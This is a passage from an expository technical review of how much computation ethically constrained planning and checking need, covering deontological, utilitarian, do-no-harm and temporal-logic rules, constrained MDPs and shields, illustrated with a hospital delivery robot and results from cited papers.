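| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher total value | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check is easy because the designer has already given every action a moral value. For a plan of 20 actions, the checker looks up 20 numbers and rejects the plan if any is negative.

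The do-no-harm check is harder because several actions can cause a harm together. Suppose the robot parks a trolley in front of a fire door and later drops a laundry bag in the same place. The door would still be blocked if the robot skipped only one of these actions, so a checker that tested them one by one would approve the plan. It finds the harm only when it leaves out both.

In general, the robot may have to try every subset of the plan's actions. A plan of 20 actions has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, and simulating the plan without a given subset takes up to 20 steps. That makes up to about 21 million steps, or 21 seconds at a million steps a second. In its 0.1 seconds, the robot could check a plan of at most 12 actions this way. A plan of 30 actions would take about nine hours.

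The problem is in co-NP because a single subset of a plan's actions can prove that the plan is impermissible. Simulating the plan without those actions shows that the harm disappears. To prove that the problem is also co-NP-hard, Lindner and colleagues turn a logical formula into a plan. For each variable, the plan has an action that makes the variable true, and skipping the action leaves it false. Each choice of actions to skip therefore corresponds to one assignment of truth values. They design the rest of the plan so that the agent could have avoided the harm only if some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

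For the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, the checker deletes effects instead of actions. If the man on the footbridge did not end up on the track, the trolley would kill the five, so his death is a means to saving them. If the man on the side track did not die, the five would still survive, so his death is a side effect. Here too, the checker may need to try different subsets. If a plan presses a light switch twice, for example, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light's final state unchanged, but deleting only one changes it. The double-effect principle includes this condition, and its other conditions take little time to check, so all of its difficulty comes from this one.

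To accept a plan, the utilitarian and Asimovian checks must also establish that no better alternative exists, even among plans unrelated to the one under review. The plan that wakes the patient in bed 2 ends at +9, but it is impermissible on the utilitarian definition if a longer route would reach the pharmacy without waking anyone.

A better plan can be extremely long. Forty yes-or-no variables describe about 1.1 trillion states, and the shortest path to the best state may pass through a large share of them. There may therefore be no short proof that a plan is impermissible, although a checker can search for a better plan using little memory. The problem becomes somewhat easier if only alternatives of up to 20 actions count. A better plan can then be verified quickly, which puts the check in co-NP, but the robot might still have to search $5^{20}$ action sequences to find it.

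The Asimovian principle can also leave an agent with no permissible option. In both trolley problems, one person dies if the agent acts and five others die if it does nothing, so either choice leads to deaths that the other would have avoided. The do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing.

### Comparing plans by values that hold over time

A designer can avoid adding special facts about the past by stating the values as conditions on whole paths. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) does this with linear temporal logic, a formal language with expressions for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot's rule about waiting becomes "it is never the case that a patient waits, stops waiting, and later waits again".

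Their example is a childcare robot that shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. It has three kinds of values, in order of priority:

1. Each child should end up with at least one toy.
2. Nobody should ever take a toy away from someone else.
3. Both children should end up with the same number of toys.

To compare two plans, the robot starts with the most important values and goes down the list until the plans differ. In one version, the better plan is the one that satisfies more values at that level. In another, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more, so for some pairs neither plan is better. For example, if the robot has two toys, it can satisfy all the values by giving one to each child. If it has only one, it should give it to one of them. But if equality were ranked first and the minimum of one toy last, the robot should keep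 the toy.

Comparing two complete plans takes polynomial time when the plans specify what everybody does. The checker simulates each plan once and tests the formulas along the resulting path. For a formula with ten symbols and a path of 20 steps, this takes roughly 200 operations. Assigning value to whole paths therefore adds little computation when the checker judges one known path. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the checker must establish that no other plan is better, as in the utilitarian check.

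Judging a plan also takes more computation when the robot does not know what others will do. If a nurse has five options at each step, each of the robot's 20-step plans could combine with about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ sequences of actions by the nurse. An optimistic agent compares plans by their best possible outcomes, and a pessimistic one by their worst. Grandi and colleagues prove that both comparisons are PSPACE-complete, even though the agent is given both plans.

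The pessimistic comparison can also fail to separate good plans from bad ones. Whatever the childcare robot does, Adam could block its moves while Beth takes toys, so all its plans have equally bad worst cases. Grandi and colleagues therefore add a test of blame. An agent is passively blameworthy for a violation if it could have prevented the violation, given what the others did. It is actively blameworthy if its own plan guarantees an avoidable violation whatever the others do. A robot that never takes a toy is not blameworthy in either sense when Beth breaks the second value. This test separates plans that the pessimistic comparison treats as equal, but it is also PSPACE-complete.

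The model assumes that everyone has the same ranked values and perfect information, and that actions have no random effects. A hospital would not fully meet any of these assumptions.

### Why two analyses of duty disagree

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, had earlier reached a less favourable result for deontology. He defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long it takes to meet each one. Hedonism was the least complex, and the other two fell into equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, say that consequentialism and deontology both take exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the analysis of plans by Lindner and colleagues, where deontology takes linear time and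 utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

Both results can be correct because they concern different formal problems. Lindner and colleagues count only the time needed to look up preassigned moral values. Reynolds starts from the conditions that an ethical position places on an action and analyses the computation needed to satisfy them.

How much the hospital robot has to compute depends on what its duty is. If it must stay out of isolation rooms, it can check an action with one lookup, but if it must never do anything that will make a patient miss a dose, it has to predict where each action leads over many steps. Both rules are duties, so knowing that an agent is deontological isn't enough to estimate how much it has to compute. The classification in the table also depends on which principles are called duties. Many people would call "do no harm" a duty, but the paper treats it as a principle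 about consequences, and checking whether a plan satisfies it is co-NP-complete.

### Turning good outcomes into rules

Worst-case classes do not show how much computation an agent uses when the same situations keep coming back. Stenseke and Balkenius measured this in a small simulation. It contained ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and each action had a consequence worth between -40 and +40 points. The agents did not know these values at first and had to discover them by acting. The researchers ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted every machine operation as one unit of time:

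- ConsExplore tries every action available in a situation. After that, it compares all the recorded consequences each time and takes the best action.
- ConsExploit takes the first action it knows to have a positive consequence, and tries new ones only until it finds one.
- ConsExploreDeo explores like the first algorithm, but then stores the best action as a rule for that situation and follows the rule from then on.

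ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo all began to level off after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore, but it chose satisfactory actions and missed better ones. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal values as ConsExplore with one twentieth of the computation.

The rule saves time because it replaces a repeated comparison with a lookup. Each situation came up about 30 times on average, so the agent could reuse its rules. If every situation were new, storing rules would save no time. The factor of 20 is therefore specific to the situations in this simulation.

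The simulation also omits the dependence between decisions that makes planning computationally demanding. Each decision ends with its consequence and doesn't affect which situation comes next, so an agent can learn what an action is worth by trying it once. In the ward, the value of turning right at the junction depends on what the robot does over the next three steps, so the robot may learn little from one attempt. In sequential problems, the counterpart of ConsExploreDeo's rules is the table of best actions that dynamic programming computes in advance.

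Exploration can also cause harm, because the agent discovers that an action is worth -40 by carrying it out. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend ConsExplore only where no action has a devastating consequence. They add that in a real system, such as a self-driving car, the ethical decision itself may take insignificant time compared with the computation for training and sensing.

### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

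Stenseke and Balkenius proposed studying "moral tractability", or which ethical problems an agent can solve with its limited time, memory and knowledge. Stenseke later applied the idea to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The reasons include the number of possible combinations of actions, uncertainty about causes, incomplete observation, the behaviour of other agents, and the difficulty of learning. If human moral thinking has similar limits, a moral theory cannot reasonably require people to solve problems beyond them.

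"Perfect" is a demanding standard here. Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions to each problem as defined in the moral theory, because the theory requires the agent to do what is best, not what is nearly best. Some of the results behind the conclusion are proofs of undecidability, which no amount of computing power can overcome. Most are hardness results, which do not rule out a machine being perfect on every input it actually receives.

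In a delivery plan, for instance, few actions can affect a particular harm, unlike in the plans that encode logical formulas. If only 4 of the 20 actions can affect whether the fire door is clear, the do-no-harm check has to examine $2^4 = 16$ subsets instead of about a million. Tomorrow's plan may not be as simple, but the robot can count the relevant actions before it starts the check and ask a nurse when there are too many.

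Stenseke replies to this kind of optimism that an ethical mistake may kill someone, while an imperfect salad does little harm. That is a good reason to care about rare cases, but a hardness proof doesn't show whether the rare hard cases are the ones where the most is at stake.

Approximation helps with some principles more than others. A utilitarian could accept a plan worth 99 percent of the best, but the proof that the utilitarian check is hard also rules out this approximation as a general method. Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two facts worth 1 point each, one that the agent can always obtain and one that it can obtain only by reaching the original goal. The best possible total is 2 if the goal is reachable and 1 if it isn't. If the second fact is worth 999 points instead, the best total is either 1,000 or 1. An algorithm that always estimated the best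 total to within a factor of 100 could therefore be used to determine whether the goal is reachable, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Fast approximation must therefore rely on some feature of the particular problem.

Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan is either permissible or not, so the natural approximation is to test a random sample of subsets. In the fire-door example, a quarter of all subsets leave out both the trolley and the bag, and a random sample of twenty has only a 0.3 percent chance of including none of them. But if just one subset out of 1,048,576 reveals the harm, a sample of 5,000 has less than a 0.5 percent chance of including it. A cautious checker can reject every plan it hasn't cleared. This will forbid some harmless plans, but the robot can always do nothing. An Asimovian robot can't rely on that option, because doing nothing may also be forbidden.

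Restricting the domain has the largest effect. The hardness results apply to worlds described concisely by a few variables, but the robot's ward has only 10,000 states, so the do-no-harm check can use the same shortcut as dynamic programming. After each action in the plan, the checker records which states the robot could be in, depending on which actions it has skipped so far. There are at most 10,000 such states, and from each the robot can either take the next action or skip it. An exact check of 20 actions therefore takes at most $20 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 = 400{,}000$ steps, or 0.4 seconds instead of 21.

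The utilitarian check is even faster in this ward. If no events happen at fixed times, the checker can visit every reachable state by trying 5 actions in each of at most 10,000 states, which takes 50,000 steps. But with thirty extra deliveries there are about $10^{13}$ states, and the utilitarian search would take 1.7 years. The do-no-harm check would still take 21 seconds, because a plan of 20 actions never has more than 1,048,576 subsets. For a particular robot, the number of states and the length of the plan therefore predict the running time better than the complexity class does.

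In a small domain, the robot can judge a plan exactly, but only as the designer's model describes it. If the model has no variable for a fire door, the robot will accept a plan that blocks the door, even after checking every subset.

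## The cost of finding the best plan under an ethical constraint

The hospital robot usually has to find a plan rather than check a finished one, and the plan must follow the hospital's rules while delivering as much as possible. Some rules shorten this search by leaving fewer options. Others require the planner to track past events or account for many people at once, which can increase the computation a thousandfold or more.

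### Forbidden actions and states

Ethical rules that remove options add the least computation to planning. If a robot must not enter an isolation room, the planner deletes that action and then plans as before. If such rules remove one of five actions at every step, an exhaustive search over 20 steps covers $4^{20}$ (about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$) action sequences instead of $5^{20}$, or about 87 times fewer. The computation for dynamic programming falls by only a fifth, because it is proportional to the number of actions.

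Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, show that an existing planner needs little change to follow an ethical norm. Their simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse and should not walk through cells where people are standing. It plans with A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the most promising path first. The researchers changed the line of the algorithm that decides whether a move is legal to treat the norm as a duty, and the line that adds up the cost of a path to treat it as a utilitarian cost.

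The two versions differ more in behaviour than in code. With the penalty, the robot goes around people only if the designer sets the penalty for disturbing them above 4 in one layout, and above 8 in another where the detour is longer. With the duty, it never walks through anyone, even if it then cannot complete its patrol.

### Limits on an expected total

Some rules allow a limited amount of harm. The hospital might allow the robot to wake no more than 0.5 patients per shift on average. A constrained MDP expresses this by giving every action a cost $C(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and limiting the expected total cost to $B$. Here the cost is the expected number of patients the action wakes.

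Ordinary dynamic programming chooses the best action in each state separately. That no longer works, because whether the robot can afford to wake someone in one corridor depends on how often it wakes people elsewhere. The planner therefore solves for all states together. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d(s)$ be the probability that it starts in $s$. The problem is then

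$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C(s,a) \le B, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The first condition requires the robot to act in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. The second is the ethical limit. The objective and both conditions use only weighted sums of the unknowns $x(s,a)$, so this is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. In state $s$, the robot then takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

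For the ward, the program has 50,000 unknowns and 10,000 consistency equations, and the ethical rule adds one constraint. If the robot plans for exactly 20 steps, the program needs separate unknowns for each step, one million in total.

A planner can also subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost, run dynamic programming, and raise or lower $\lambda$ until the policy just meets the limit. Thirty rounds take 60 million operations, or a minute at a million operations a second.

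The best policy may have to be random. Suppose again that the robot can fetch the medicine, worth 10, only by waking the patient in bed 2, while delivering the blanket, worth 1, wakes nobody. If the limit is an average of 0.5 wakings per trip, the best policy fetches the medicine half the time and delivers the blanket otherwise, for an expected reward of 5.5. A policy that doesn't use chance could only deliver the blanket. The linear program solves the problem as stated, but few hospitals would want chance to decide who gets medicine.

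### Three ethical theories as constraints

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, use this kind of program to keep a robot's task separate from its ethics. The system solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi),$$

where the moral principle $\rho$ classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The alternative is to put penalties for bad behaviour into the reward function. They object that small changes to the reward can change behaviour unpredictably, and that one number then has to represent both the task and the ethics.

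They work out three simplified ethical theories. All three give constraints that are linear in $x(s,a)$:

- Under divine command theory, the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must never take an action with any chance of reaching one. With $F$ forbidden states, checking the constraint takes up to $2SAF$ operations. For the robot and 100 forbidden states, that is 10 million.
- Under prima facie duties, the designer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. With $D$ duties, this takes up to $3S^2AD+1$ operations, or 3 billion for two duties.
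- Under virtue ethics, the designer supplies trajectories of a moral exemplar, and the policy may only take actions that some exemplar took in the same state. With $M$ trajectories of at most $L$ steps, this takes up to $SA(1+3LM)$ operations, or 300 million for 100 trajectories of 20 steps.

These figures are upper bounds. The figure for duties assumes that any action can lead to any of the 10,000 states. Each of the robot's actions has only two possible outcomes, so a program that skips impossible transitions needs about 600,000 operations instead of 3 billion. The figures leave out the time to solve the linear program.

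The virtue-ethics constraint checks one action at a time, although it is derived from whole trajectories. The check does not depend on how the exemplar reached a state, so a policy can join the beginning of one exemplary trajectory to the end of another.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three theories on a simulated car that drives across a city. The car can go below, at or above the speed limit, and it meets heavy pedestrian traffic on a road with probability 0.2. They measured how much value the car loses by following an ethical constraint. Value here mostly reflects travel time.

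| Constraint | Loss on three trips |
|---|---|
| Never drive above the speed limit | 15 to 20% |
| Also never drive at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21 to 28% |
| Duties to drive carefully and smoothly, tolerance 3 | 16 to 24% |
| The same duties, tolerance 9 | 7 to 19% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21 to 28% |
| Also imitate drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 30 to 94% |

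Imitating cautious drivers led to exactly the same losses as the longer list of forbidden states, presumably because both constraints left the same best policy. The designer's settings affected the losses more than the choice of ethical theory did.

In a small user study, seven planning and robotics experts programmed moral requirements for the car in two ways. One requirement was that the car may drive too fast for the traffic at most once per trip "in expectation". Defining duties and penalties took the experts 24 minutes on average, and every resulting policy was optimal and met the requirements. Editing the reward function took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too slow or broke the requirements.

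### What an average can hide

A car that speeds once on every trip meets that requirement, and so does a car that speeds 20 times on one trip in 20 and never on the others. The linear program does not distinguish between these two patterns of speeding, because $x(s,a)$ is an average over all trips. If the second car earns slightly more reward, it ranks higher.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests whether this matters for trained agents, using Craftax, a survival game where an agent gathers resources and fights or hunts creatures. The study added three ethical rules: do not kill harmless animals, do not cut more than 8 units of wood per episode, and do not attack hostile creatures from a distance. Breaking a rule gained the agent points in the game.

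They compared four training methods. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and may end the episode. Another varies the weight of the penalty. A third adjusts the penalty until the average number of violations meets a limit, as in a constrained MDP. The fourth scores each episode as a whole with the function

$$u(R,v) = \sigma\big(12(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R - \rho v,$$

where $R$ is the game score, $v$ is the number of violations, $k$ is the number allowed per episode, $\rho$ is a small charge per violation and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. With $k=1$ and $\rho=1$, an episode with a game score of 34 and one violation is worth 32.9. With two violations it is worth -1.9, and a good score in another episode can't make up for it.

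The study trained 183 agents for a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting, and evaluated each setting on about 2,400 episodes. Without ethical training, agents scored 37.1 and killed a harmless animal in 95 percent of episodes. Near-perfect compliance cost every method 5 to 6 points. Judged by average score and average violations, the four methods were practically the same. The differences appeared when the researchers picked agents with similar scores and counted kills per episode:

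| Training method | Game score | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The agent with the weighted penalty is a poor comparison because it scored higher and killed more often overall, so it would be expected to have more bad episodes. The agent with a limit on the average is a better comparison. It killed in fewer episodes than the agent with a per-episode limit, but exceeded one kill three times as often, though both rates are low. The gap was much larger for the rule about wood. Agents with a limit on the average went more than one unit over the allowance in 55 percent of episodes, compared with 10 percent for agents with a per-episode limit. However,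 one training run under this rule collapsed, and the agents made little use of the one violation they were allowed. The results for the rule about distant attacks are not very informative, because even unconstrained agents almost never broke it.

The agent with the per-episode limit also received its running totals of game score and penalties as input, since the right action depends on whether it has already used up its allowance. To test whether this memory explained the result, Singh and colleagues also gave it to agents with a weighted penalty. It made little difference there, with 1.12 kills in the worst tenth of episodes compared with 1.18 for a similar agent without it. An agent therefore needs a training objective that uses the memory.

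### Limits that hold on every path

Training against a per-episode limit makes violations rare but can't exclude them. A stricter rule sets a budget that the robot must not exceed on any trajectory. For instance, the total noise it makes during a night shift might have to stay below 1. The planner must track how much of the budget the robot has already used. If noise comes in arbitrary amounts, 20 errands can produce as many as $2^{20}$ different totals, and the planner must compute a separate value for each.

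*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy under a strict budget is NP-hard, so an average limit is easier to plan for. The paper avoids this difficulty by allowing small overruns, which lets the planner group similar total costs.

A simple version for the robot would allow a total of 1.1 instead of 1. The planner rounds the noise of each action down to a multiple of 0.005, so after 20 steps the rounded total is less than 0.1 below the true total. This gives 201 possible totals and about 2 million combinations of state and total, which take 400 million operations, or just under seven minutes. Because the planner only rounds down, every plan within the original limit is still available, so the plan it finds earns at least as much reward as the best of those. Reducing the allowed overrun from 0.1 to 0.01 would take ten times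 as much computation.

Other rules limit the probability of a violation. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider obligations such as "with probability at least 0.9, wake nobody until the medicine has arrived". They express these in a logic of obligation for agents that act under uncertainty. Their algorithm looks for the best policy that involves no randomness of its own:

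1. It starts with a policy that meets the obligation.
2. For every state, it computes the probability that the agent keeps the rule from there under the current policy.
3. For each action in a state, it averages these probabilities over the possible next states, and discards the action if the result is below the threshold.
4. It switches to the best remaining action if this increases the expected reward.
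5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes.

The paper proves that the result is a local optimum, meaning that changing the action in any single state would not improve it without breaking the rule, although changing two actions at once might. In tests on problems with four and six states, the algorithm took 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, but on the larger problem it stopped at a policy that was not the best. Adding random changes helped it move past that policy, though under the more demanding of the two rules it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

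The test in step 3 can also accept a change that makes the policy fail. Suppose the robot is at the pharmacy door, and its current policy delivers the medicine with probability 0.95. Waiting for one step and then following that policy succeeds just as often, so waiting passes the test. But if the planner makes waiting the policy for that state, perhaps because the state earns a reward, the robot will wait there forever. A safe version has to recompute the probability after each change. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their experiments.

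Even without this extra check, the method would be slow in the ward because it re-evaluates the whole policy for every state it visits. Each evaluation takes 20 rounds of 20,000 operations, so one pass over the 10,000 states takes at least 4 billion operations.

### Rules that depend on the past

The robot's state must include which patients have already waited to enforce the rule that no patient may wait twice. This takes one bit per patient, so ten patients give 1,024 combinations. State augmentation adds as much computation as the ten extra deliveries did earlier. Dynamic programming takes about 2 billion operations instead of 2 million, or 34 minutes instead of 2 seconds at a million operations a second. With twenty patients, it would take 24 days.

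Most of this computation happens offline, though the robot's table of actions grows to 205 million entries. The planner can also skip combinations that can't occur. If at most three more patients can start waiting within 20 steps, only $1+10+45+120 = 176$ combinations are reachable from the start of a shift, and the calculation shrinks to about 350 million operations.

Designers can derive the necessary memory from a formal statement of the rule. A rule such as "no medication before breakfast" is a short formula in linear temporal logic, which the previous section introduced. Software can translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that processes the trajectory step by step and tracks only which of a few states it is in. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no breakfast yet" and "breakfast eaten", and signals a violation if medication arrives in the first. The planner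 then treats each pair of a ward state and an automaton state as one state, which doubles the computation to 4 million operations. Ten independent rules of this kind multiply the original computation by 1,024.

A single formula can have the same effect. For the rule "whenever a patient calls, the robot must send a status message exactly ten steps later", the automaton must record whether anyone called at each of the last ten steps, which again gives 1,024 combinations. Each further step of delay adds one "next" to the formula and doubles the automaton's size. In the worst case, the size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, because the planner needs a deterministic automaton, one in which the current state and input determine a single next state.

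A small change to the rule can remove most of this computation. If the robot must respond within ten steps, and one response settles all open calls, it only needs to remember the age of the oldest unanswered call. Two histories can share a memory value if every possible future would lead to the same verdict on both. The table compares several rules, again assuming that each action has only two outcomes.

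| Rule | What the robot must remember | Possible values | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of isolation rooms | Nothing | 1 | 2 million or fewer |
| No more than three waits in total | Number of waits so far | 4 | 8 million |
| Respond to every call within ten steps | Age of the oldest open call | 11 | 22 million |
| No patient waits twice | Which of ten patients have waited | 1,024 | 2 billion |
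| Send a message exactly ten steps after every call | The steps at which someone called | 1,024 | 2 billion |

A rule about a number can require the planner to track more than a count. The warehouse robot must cover a certain share of the cells along the wall. Jones and Wray describe its state as a position and the number of cells covered so far, but the program also records which cells have been covered. The count alone wouldn't show whether the next cell was new. For a wall of 40 cells, there are 41 possible counts but about 1.1 trillion possible sets of covered cells.

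Penalties in the reward function do not remove the need for memory. Makarova and Abbas cite proofs that, for some requirements in linear temporal logic, no way of assigning rewards to individual states makes the best policy satisfy the requirement. Their example is a home care robot that should usually serve breakfast after the shower, and give medication after breakfast except on fasting days. If the state doesn't show whether breakfast has been served, the robot gets the same reward for giving medication before breakfast as after it.

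### Counting other people's interests

Some principles require the robot to compare its actions with the alternatives and to consider everyone affected. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the constrained-policy approach to such principles. A moral community is the set of individuals whose interests count. In its model, the designer gives each member a set of possible states and a value function for how well off they are in each state.

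They warn that the cost of generating constraints can in some cases grow exponentially with the size of the community. This would happen in the ward if the planner had to track all patients jointly. If each patient has 100 possible states, four patients have $100^4$, or 100 million, joint states, and ten have $10^{20}$. The three principles in the paper avoid this by evaluating members separately, so the cost grows only in proportion to their number:

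- The Golden Rule permits an action if it lowers no member's expected value by more than a tolerance.
- Act utilitarianism permits an action if the members' total expected value comes within a tolerance of the best available in that state.
- The veil of ignorance requires the robot's own value to be close to that of any member in the same situation, ignoring certain facts such as who has the right of way.

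Separate evaluation can still take a long time. For the robot and four patients with 100 states each, the paper's upper bound for the Golden Rule is about $6 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or nearly two years at a million operations a second. Act utilitarianism takes five times as many because it compares each action with the others. But most of these operations concern impossible transitions. If each of the robot's actions has two outcomes, and each outcome can change a patient's state in two ways, the Golden Rule takes about 260 million operations, or a little over four minutes. The veil of ignorance doesn't require predicting how an action affects others, and takes 16 million operations if it hides two facts.

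Nashed and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of cars merging into one lane. Actual running times were far below the upper bounds because most transitions had probability zero. With about 100 states per car and a community of four, the program produced policies in under a second.

The principles also differed in whether they permitted the car any policy. Act utilitarianism always permitted at least one. With a tolerance below 1.8, the car always let others merge, and above 3.8 it never did. The veil of ignorance permitted no policy until the tolerance reached 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the hidden facts. When the researchers added a risk of accidents, the Golden Rule permitted no policy at tolerances below 0.5. They consider it an advantage that a principle can rule out every policy, because this gives designers a reason to ask whether a machine should be doing the task.

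The act-utilitarian constraint requires far less computation than the PSPACE-complete check of a whole plan, partly because it assumes each member's value function is already known. Someone has to compute those functions first, which can be a separate planning problem for each member. If the functions are wrong, the robot will optimise the wrong total.

### Several moral theories at once

People in a hospital may not agree on one moral theory. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) let a planner use several theories, ranked by importance, with ties allowed. They exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

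With several ethical theories, dynamic programming can't store just one value per state, because a quick route may be better for the patient who needs medicine but worse for the patient who wakes up. The planner instead stores a set of vectors, each with one value per theory, and drops a vector only if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This set can become very large. If the robot passes ten rooms and can go through each either quickly or quietly, the planner may have to keep vectors for up to 1,024 combinations.

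The algorithm has two stages. It first searches forward from the present state, using rough value estimates to skip unpromising states, until it has found all the policies that no other policy beats. If the designer has set a budget for non-moral costs such as time, it also discards policies that exceed it.

The second stage compares the remaining policies by how they would look in hindsight. It lists every trajectory each policy could produce. A trajectory is open to objection if, under some theory, another policy could have led to a better result and also had a better expected result beforehand, so bad luck alone doesn't count against a policy. A higher-ranked theory can block an objection based on a lower-ranked one. The planner adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that are open to objection, counting each objection separately, and chooses the policy with the lowest total, which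 the paper calls its non-acceptability.

Kolker and colleagues applied this to a well-known dilemma. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He can wait 200 minutes for a delivery and probably die, or take insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may then die herself. The model uses ten-minute steps and has 286 state-time pairs.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability | Time |
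|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equally ranked | Steal | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 | 53 ms |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 | 66 ms |
| Hal's and Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, equally ranked | Steal | 0.237 | 70 ms |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 | 77 ms |

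According to the paper, more moral considerations lead to longer running times. The evidence for this is thin, because changing the ranking from equal to "Hal first" added 14 ms without adding any considerations. All these runs used the same small model, so they don't show how running time grows with the number of states. The search examined 84 percent of the state-time pairs, which suggests that the value estimates saved little work here.

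Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The main reason is the second stage. Each of the robot's actions has two outcomes, so a single 20-step policy can produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, trajectories, and going through them takes roughly 20 million steps. At a million steps a second, doing this for the 1,024 policies left after the first stage would take almost six hours, not counting the time to compare the policies. Kolker and colleagues suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling trajectories at random. Sampling would make the second stage much faster, but it could miss a rare trajectory that would give the most reason for regret.

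## Enforcing constraints on whole paths with one-step checks

The hospital robot can avoid most of this computation when choosing a move if it knows in advance which states still allow it to keep a rule. Before each move, it then only has to check that the move leads to one of those states.

### A corridor with no way out

Suppose porters bring a stretcher through a six-cell corridor at a fixed time. The corridor is too narrow for the stretcher to pass a robot, so the robot must be out of it by then. A myopic check forbids only moves that block the stretcher immediately. The robot enters the first cell five steps before the stretcher arrives and moves forward one cell per step. The check permits each of these moves because the stretcher has not arrived yet. One step before it arrives, the robot is in the fifth cell. It can go on to the sixth, go back to the fourth or wait, and each of these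 blocks the stretcher.

The robot made its mistake two moves earlier, when it went from the third cell to the fourth. In the third cell, it had three steps left and could still have backed out in three moves. In the fourth, it had two steps left, but the nearest exit was three moves away. It was then in an ethical dead end, meaning that it had not yet broken a rule but every possible continuation would break one.

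A planner can find all dead ends by working backwards. Let $G$ be the set of states that do not themselves break the rule. Then $K_0 = G$, and

$$K_h = \{\, s \in G : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } K_{h-1} \,\}.$$

$K_h$ contains the states from which the robot can keep the rule for $h$ more steps, whatever the random outcomes. If a round removes no states, further rounds won't either, and the robot can keep the rule over any horizon from the remaining set $K$. In the corridor, a cell belongs to $K$ if the number of moves to the nearest exit is at most the number of steps left.

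The robot may now take an action only if every state that action can lead to is in $K$. Every state in $K$ has at least one such action, so a robot that starts in $K$ stays there, and it never breaks the rule or runs out of permitted actions. In the third cell with three steps left, the only permitted action is turning back.

This check takes at most 10 lookups. Computing the set $K$ takes 100,000 operations per round, the same as dynamic programming, and storing it takes one bit per state. If the rule has no time limit, every round except the last removes at least one state, so the calculation takes at most about a billion operations, or 17 minutes at a million operations per second. $K$ stores the result of planning for a rule, much as a value function stores the result of planning for reward.

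Enforcing a rule about the past requires the augmented state from the previous section, which records who has already waited. With that record, the check also stops the robot from going to bed 7 first if that would make a second wait unavoidable for bed 4.

The planner also has to consider all the rules together. Suppose a passage has two exits, one through an isolation room and one past a patient the robot must not wake. From inside the passage, the robot can keep either rule, but not both. The passage therefore belongs to each rule's separate set, and a robot that checks the sets separately will enter it and have to break a rule. A joint calculation avoids this, but the memory needed for each rule then multiplies, as with the temporal-logic norms in the previous section.

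### Shields and acceptable risk

Researchers call a component that performs such a check a shield. It can replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it, or remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes them beforehand. It takes a model and a formal safety property, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. The agent can therefore train with the shield in place, without having to cause accidents to learn what to avoid.

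A shield that tolerates no risk can forbid too much. If someone may step in front of the robot at any move, there is always some chance that it won't get out of the corridor in time. Suppose each move has a 10 percent chance of being blocked and the robot has five steps to make three moves. It fails only 0.9 percent of the time, but the shield would still keep it out of the corridor.

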